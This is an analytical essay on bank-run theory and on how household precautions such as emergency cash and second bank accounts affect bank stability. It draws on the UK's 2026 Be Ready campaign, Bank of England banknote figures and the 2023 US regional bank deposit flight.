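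In this example, waiting pays better than withdrawing only if fewer than 60 people withdraw. At 60 withdrawals, the bank has £25 of loans left, which will grow to £50, so each of the 40 people who waited gets £1.25, the same as those who left.

Calm and a bank run are both self-sustaining. In Diamond and Dybvig's account, a shift in expectations, "which could depend on almost anything", is enough to turn calm into a run, so a failed login page could start one.

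The model gives no probability for a run, because nothing in it determines which of the two outcomes occurs. In *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005), Goldstein and Pauzner filled this gap by assuming, more realistically, that each depositor gets her own slightly inaccurate reading of how likely the bank's investments are to pay off.

A depositor who gets a terrible reading of the bank's prospects withdraws whatever she thinks the others will do. Someone with a slightly better reading knows that others have probably had terrible ones and will withdraw, so she withdraws too, and the same reasoning applies to each slightly better reading in turn. It also works downwards from depositors whose readings are so good that they would stay regardless. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single critical value, and there is a run if the bank's prospects are worse than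 that, but not if they are better.

These runs are still panics, since most of the people who withdraw would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay. Goldstein and Pauzner also found that the urge to withdraw is strongest when withdrawals are just large enough to bankrupt the bank. In a full run the urge is a little weaker, because a latecomer will probably get nothing by joining the queue.

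A later paper, *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, has depositors estimate what the bank's loans would fetch if it called them in early. The point at which they run therefore depends partly on the bank's balance sheet, which hedging changes.

### One bank before and after its customers hedge

Banks make loans that "cannot be sold quickly at a high price" (Diamond 2007, *Banks and Liquidity Creation*). Most also keep some cash, and *Bank Runs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, extends the 1983 model to banks that hold both loans and cash.

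Take a bank that owes depositors 100 and has 20 in cash and 85 in loans. Its assets exceed its debts by 5, which is its capital. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets 75% of their value.

The bank pays the first 20 of withdrawals from cash and loses nothing. After that it must sell loans, and to raise 3 it has to sell 4, so every 3 it raises costs it 1. Its capital of 5 is gone once it has raised 15. The bank therefore becomes insolvent when withdrawals pass 35. The general rule is:

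withdrawals it can survive = cash + capital × price ÷ (1 − price)

With a price of 0.75, each unit of capital covers 3 units of withdrawals.

Now let savers take out 5 in calm times to keep at home. What happens next depends on the bank.

| | Cash | Loans | Deposits | Further withdrawals it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone hedges | 20 | 85 | 100 | 35 (35% of deposits) |
| Savers take 5; the bank does nothing | 15 | 85 | 95 | 30 (32%) |
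| Savers take 5; the bank turns 5 of loans into cash at full value | 20 | 80 | 95 | 35 (37%) |
| Savers take 5; the bank sells loans in a hurry to replace the cash | 20 | 78.3 | 95 | 30 (32%) |

Depositors' hedging weakens a bank that does nothing in response. A bank that rebuilds its cash by converting loans at full value ends up slightly stronger than before, because the same cash and capital now back fewer deposits. The easiest way to do this is to keep loan repayments as cash instead of lending them out again, which takes about three months if 2% of the loans come due each month. A bank that raises the cash in a day by selling loans gets only 75% of their value and ends up no safer than if it had done nothing.

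So whether hedging helps depends largely on timing. If savers withdraw 5 in a quiet June, the bank has until September to adjust, but the same withdrawals on the morning after an attack start the run.

The effect of hedging also depends on what the hedgers would have done otherwise. If they would have withdrawn 5 in the panic anyway, the bank's 35 would have left only 30 for everyone else. Withdrawing the 5 early still leaves 30 if the bank fails to rebuild its cash, and leaves 35 if it succeeds. Hedging therefore weakens the bank only when it is done by people who would never have run.

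#### Calmer savers

The table treats savers as equally nervous whether or not they have a second account or cash at home. But a family that would withdraw money because the rent is due on Friday has much less reason to if the rent money is already in a drawer. In Diamond and Dybvig's terms, the family has moved from the group that needs money now to the group that can wait, at least for a few days.

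Suppose half the bank's savers have each put aside a tenth of their money, which makes up the 5. These hedged savers have 45 left in the bank, and the other half still have 50. After an outage, unhedged savers withdraw 40% of their money. If nobody had hedged, withdrawals would total 40 and the bank would be insolvent. The next table shows what happens if the hedged savers are calmer.

| Share of hedged savers' money that leaves | Total withdrawn | Bank that did not rebuild its cash (limit 30) | Bank that did (limit 35) |
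|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no calmer) | 38 | Insolvent | Insolvent |
| 30% | 33.5 | Insolvent | Survives |
| 20% | 29 | Survives | Survives |

If holding a second account and cash at home halves depositors' urge to run, the bank survives even though it did nothing to prepare. If these hedges don't calm anyone, the bank fails either way. These figures are invented, and the real ones are the main thing to know before recommending hedges. Measuring them would take records of individual accounts during a long outage.

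The example makes pessimistic assumptions. If a central bank lent against the loans at 95% of their value, the rule would give a limit of 115, more than all the deposits, so withdrawals alone could not make this bank insolvent. The 5% of deposits that savers take home is also far more than any real campaign has moved.

### Four hedges compared

People protect themselves from different dangers, and some of the methods are much harder on everyone else.

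| Hedge | What it protects against | What it does not protect against | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few days' cash at home | Card, app or power failures | Long outages; theft or fire at home | Small if gradual; a rush can empty cash machines |
| A second account with some money in it | An outage at one bank | A failure that hits both banks | Roughly neutral in calm times; makes it easier to leave in a panic |
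| Splitting savings to stay under the insurance limit | Losing money when a bank fails | Being locked out, unless each bank is easy to pay from | Fewer people with a reason to run |
| Moving everything to a large bank | The failure of a small bank | An outage at the large bank | Drains smaller banks and concentrates risk |

Cash is the only one of the four options that works when a shop can't accept any cards, and the only one that takes money out of the banks entirely.

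A second account mostly moves money between banks. If customers of Bank A and Bank B shift the same amount to each other's bank, the transfers cancel and both banks have the deposits and cash they started with. The transfers won't quite cancel in practice, since banks with good apps may attract more than their share of new accounts.

The drawback is that a second account makes it easier to join a run. A customer with one account who wants to leave her bank must first open another and pass an identity check, and by then the scare may be over. If she already has a backup account, she can move everything in a minute, and so can her AI agent if she has one that makes payments. The second account also reduces her need to run, which probably matters more for households with modest, fully insured balances. The easier exit may matter more for a company with $25 million in one place.

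Splitting savings to stay under the insurance limit helps fewer people than advice columns suggest. A household with $3,000 gains nothing, while an American with $400,000 in her own name at one bank can insure all of it by moving half to another. Banks lose little if customers' transfers between them cancel out. A US bank can also split her deposit through a deposit-swapping network, which places the excess at other banks and sends back an equal amount from their customers. But she still reaches all the money through one bank, so if that bank goes offline, she can't get to any of it.

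Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, now splits his money among three banks. My Money Blog's *AI pioneer divide your assets* quotes him as worrying that attackers might take down a Canadian bank and sell the shares it holds for him. He expects that if one bank were hit, "the others will get a lot more serious". That is sensible if attacks come one at a time with a pause in between, but the intruders in South Korea got into 16 financial firms in about two weeks.

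### The move to large banks in 2023

Of the hedges open to depositors, we have the best evidence on moving everything to a large bank, and most of it is discouraging for the banks that customers left. *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Crisis of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024) used confidential weekly reports to the Federal Reserve from about 670 US banking organisations, which hold 80% of the country's banking assets.

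In the week ending 15 March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed, deposits at banks with at least $250 billion in assets grew roughly 3 percentage points faster than at banks with less than $100 billion. In the week ending 3 May, after regulators seized First Republic, the gap was about 2 points. These are large gaps for one week, since average weekly growth in the sample was close to zero. For a small bank with $10 billion in deposits, 3 points is $300 million.

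The researchers infer that depositors trusted large banks partly because of stricter supervision, or because they expected the government to rescue those banks. Better interest rates did not attract the money, and a gap between large banks and others remained after the researchers allowed for differences in uninsured deposits and paper losses.

Much of the money stayed away, and differences between the banks that lost the most deposits and those that gained were still visible at the end of July. Lending grew more slowly at the banks that lost the most, mainly in home loans, and the banks that gained deposits did not lend more to make up for it. Caglio and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the withdrawals caused the slowdown, since the weakest banks may have had other reasons to lend less. Their data also cover all depositors, and companies led the runs that spring, so the study is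 a poor guide to what ordinary families did.

Even so, it shows how a precaution can hurt others. A depositor who left a small bank on 13 March saw herself as protecting her savings, but her withdrawal may be why the bank turned down her neighbour's mortgage application in June. The large banks tried to return some of the money. On 16 March, 11 of them deposited $30 billion with First Republic, which lost about $100 billion in deposits that month, but it still failed on 1 May.

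Moving to a large bank also may not protect customers from cyberattacks. Large banks can have trouble despite big security budgets, as Chase did in November 2026, and every customer who moves to one adds to the number of people a single outage can affect. For most households, keeping the old account and opening a small one at a large bank would give more protection and do less damage than switching banks entirely.

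### When the second account fails too

A backup account is useful only if it keeps working when the main one stops. LHV Bank, a UK bank owned by an Estonian group, warned that many banking brands share a licence with a sister brand and often run on the same systems, so one outage could lock a customer out of both accounts, according to the Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026). The bank advised people to check for a shared licence, choose cards from different networks, keep the backup account active and leave some money in it.

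LHV presumably stands to gain from its advice to hold a second account at a bank with a separate licence, but the advice is sound. If anything, it doesn't go far enough. Lloyds and Halifax have separate licences, but both belong to Lloyds Banking Group, and both had trouble on 20 October 2025 when Amazon's cloud failed. Two unrelated banks can also share a supplier.

A supplier shared by two banks can remove much of the protection a second account offers. Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of being offline on the worst day of a wave of attacks. A customer with one account has a 10% chance of being locked out. If she has an account at each bank and their outages are independent, the chance of being locked out of both is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If half of each bank's risk comes from a shared supplier, the chance is about 5%. The second account still halves her risk, which makes it worth an evening's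 paperwork, but she probably thinks it cuts the risk by 90%.

Three checks would catch most of the links that a customer can see:

- whether the two brands have the same parent company
- whether the cards use different networks, such as Visa and Mastercard
- whether she could use the second account without her phone, since a dead or stolen phone can disable two banking apps together.

She also has to put money in the backup account beforehand, because she can't transfer anything out of her main bank once it is offline. A week's spending on food and travel is a reasonable amount. If the main bank also receives her wages, she might keep enough in the backup account to cover the rent, though that is a much larger sum to leave idle.

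### Be Ready and the second-account remarks

The British government launched its Be Ready campaign on 22 October 2026 to ask households to prepare for three days without essential services because of a storm, a power cut or a cyberattack (IBTimes UK, *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks*, 2026). The checklist includes three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking, torches, a battery-powered or wind-up radio, and some cash in case cards and cash machines stop working.

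Dan Jarvis, the security minister, presented the Be Ready campaign as a three-year effort, and much of its advice dates from 2024. El Folio's *Los británicos guardan hasta 700 millones ante emergencias* (2026) describes the cash element as a small reserve of notes and coins. Nothing in the campaign suggested that banks were in financial trouble.

About six weeks later, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC's *Today* programme that he had two bank accounts and that others might consider doing the same. He also said people should be "very assured" that British banks were among the best protected in the world (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). Speaking to The Times, Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, also invited people to ask themselves whether they had more than one account.

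IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office then called Narayan's suggestion his personal view, and Haberler's *İngiltere'de Bakan Narayan siber risklere karşı ikinci banka hesabını önerdi* (2026) adds that a spokesperson said it was not official advice.

So the public heard a minister recommend a second account, a regulator hint at one, and the government recommend cash but not the account. That distinction is odd, because a second account strains the banking system less than cash does. A clear statement either way would have been better than making a recommendation and then partly withdrawing it, which invites people to wonder what the minister knew.

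Eleven years earlier, IT Security Guru's *Bank of England adviser* (2015) had already carried the headline advice that everyone should have two bank accounts in case of a cyberattack.

### How much cash British households took out

Two figures for the extra cash appeared in the press in late November 2026, £1.5 billion and £700 million. They measure different things.

The larger one comes from the Bank of England's weekly accounts. The value of banknotes in circulation rose by £1.513 billion, or 1.5%, from £99.598 billion on 21 October, the day before the launch, to £101.111 billion on 25 November.

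Some of this rise happens every year, as shops and households stock up on cash for Christmas. Bloomberg estimated that up to £700 million of it was unusual for the season. If so, the ordinary increase would have been about £800 million, and notes went out at nearly twice the normal pace. This agrees with *British households are hoarding emergency supplies* (Ma, 2026), which reports a pace about double that of the three previous years.

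The historical comparisons can also both be true. The rise was the largest for the period since 2014 in percentage terms, according to El Folio. In pounds, it was the second largest for the period since the start of the century, behind 2009, after the financial crisis.

With about 28 million households in the UK and very roughly £2 trillion in household deposits, the figures look less dramatic.

| | Total | Per household | Share of household deposits |
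|---|---|---|---|
| Full rise in banknotes, 21 October to 25 November | £1.513 billion | £54 | 0.08% |
| Part above the usual seasonal rise | Up to £700 million | £25 | 0.035% |

An average of £25 per household could mean that a quarter of households put aside £100 each. Savers in the worked example took out 5% of deposits, which is more than a hundred times the £700 million put aside here. Cash machines also coped, since they paid out roughly £1.5 billion a week in 2024 and an extra £700 million over five weeks adds about 9%.

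The banknote figures include notes that businesses hold, so nobody can tell how much of the increase is in people's homes. The Bank of England gave no reason for the increase, and the campaign coincided with attacks that may have frightened people into holding more cash. Criminals attacked hundreds of organisations around the world in October, and North Korea stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The department that pays British benefits also took many of its services offline on Friday 27 November, but that was too late to affect the figures.

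Supermarket sales suggest that the Be Ready campaign had at least some influence. The volume of goods sold by food stores rose 0.8% in October, and supermarkets told the Office for National Statistics that the campaign had boosted sales of tinned food and long-life milk. People who withdraw £50 and buy long-life milk are probably working through a checklist, because people who have lost faith in their bank withdraw more and don't usually stock up on food at the same time.

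The remarks about second accounts came after the period these figures cover, so the remarks can't explain any of the rise. The number of people who opened a second account in December will be a better test of how much what officials say can influence depositors.

### How much cash other countries recommend

Before Britain's campaign began, other European authorities had recommended keeping emergency cash, and some said how much. In May 2025 the Dutch central bank advised keeping €70 per adult and €30 per child, to cover 72 hours of necessities. A Swedish civil-defence brochure sent to every household in late 2024 recommends keeping enough cash for at least a week, preferably in different denominations.

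Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping about €70 to €100 in cash per household member, or enough for around three days. The European Central Bank cited these recommendations in a September 2025 article on how people used cash in four crises, including the Greek debt crisis and the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The bank has not set a standard amount for the whole euro area.

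| Source | How long it should last | Amount for two adults and two children |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch central bank | 3 days | €200 |
| Range in the European Central Bank's article | About 3 days | €280 to €400 |
| Swedish brochure | At least a week | Whatever the household spends |
| Be Ready (UK) | 3 days | A small reserve |

The Swedish advice is the most demanding and probably the most realistic, because Bank Sepah in Iran took ten days to recover fully, according to its supplier. Many people in Sweden hardly ever handle banknotes, so a family there may have no cash at home to start with.

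Naming an amount, such as €70, lets people know when they have enough cash and lets the central bank work out beforehand how many notes it will need. Someone who hears only "keep some cash" on a frightening day may decide that £1,000 is safer than £100.

If everyone in the UK followed the advice at the Dutch rate, they would need about £3.7 billion in cash. That is under 0.2% of household deposits, so the banks could easily afford it. It is also about two and a half weeks of normal cash machine withdrawals. The extra demand would be barely noticeable if spread over a year, but if everyone tried to withdraw the money on one Saturday, most machines would be empty by lunchtime. Pictures of the empty machines would then do more harm than the missing money.

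### Does the advice itself cause alarm?

Critics of such campaigns worry that telling people to prepare for a banking outage makes them think one is coming. Claer Barrett's Straits Times column *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (2026) makes that connection. It describes one friend who has bought a generator and another who has tinned food in the shed, and refers to the previous week's "AI-induced cyberpanic". By then officials were discussing second accounts, while rumours about broken encryption were still recent.

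In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, a public warning could harm even people who don't believe it. If a minister tells ten million listeners to have a backup, each knows that the others heard it too, so someone who trusts her bank completely may still wonder whether the rest are about to withdraw.

Households without any reserve are probably the most likely to panic, because insured savers mainly fear a delay in getting their money and these households can't get through one. A family with £150 in a drawer can ignore a rumour for three days, by which time it is usually clear whether it is true. This is an inference rather than an observed result.

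The British figures support the advice so far. Five weeks of campaigning, during an autumn with many real attacks, moved at most an extra 0.035% of household deposits into banknotes. Even if one household in a thousand had been frightened into emptying an average-sized account, banks would have lost about £2 billion, or 0.1% of household deposits, which they could have replaced from repaid loans within days.

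But the campaign ran while British banks were working. If the same minister gave the same advice on the second day of an outage at a large bank, listeners would take it to mean "get your cash out now". Such advice is best given when nothing is wrong, and repeated every year so that nobody reads anything into the timing. Once an outage has begun, officials would do better to tell people which cards and shops still work, and leave advice about household reserves for later.

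### Who cannot afford to hedge

Most advice about backups assumes that the household has money to spare. In the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey of British adults, one in ten had no cash savings, and another 21% had less than £1,000. A parent with £40 to last until payday can't keep £150 in cash at home and has little to put in a second account.

Holding money in reserve is expensive for people who are usually overdrawn. British overdrafts typically charge about 40% interest a year, so keeping £100 in an envelope instead of using it to reduce the overdraft costs around £40 a year. A comfortable household loses only a pound or two in interest on the same amount. Splitting money between two accounts also makes it easier to miss a direct debit, and a missed payment can damage a credit record.

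People also face obstacles other than a lack of money. Cash isn't safe in a shared house or with a controlling partner, and banks can refuse a second account to someone with a poor credit history or the wrong documents. Small firms can be short of money too. A café can keep £300 in the till but may not have a spare month's wages to keep at another bank.

An outage hurts people soonest when £40 is all they have for food. They also have the strongest reason to join a queue at the first sign of trouble. Their withdrawals are too small to endanger a bank, but larger depositors who see the queue on television wouldn't know that and might take out their own money.

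Advising people without savings to save more won't help them in time for an imminent outage. They need something that works without savings, such as offline card payments like Norway's or an emergency cash advance from their bank. If a bank advanced £50 each to 50,000 of its poorest customers during an outage and a tenth of the money was never repaid, it would lose £250,000.
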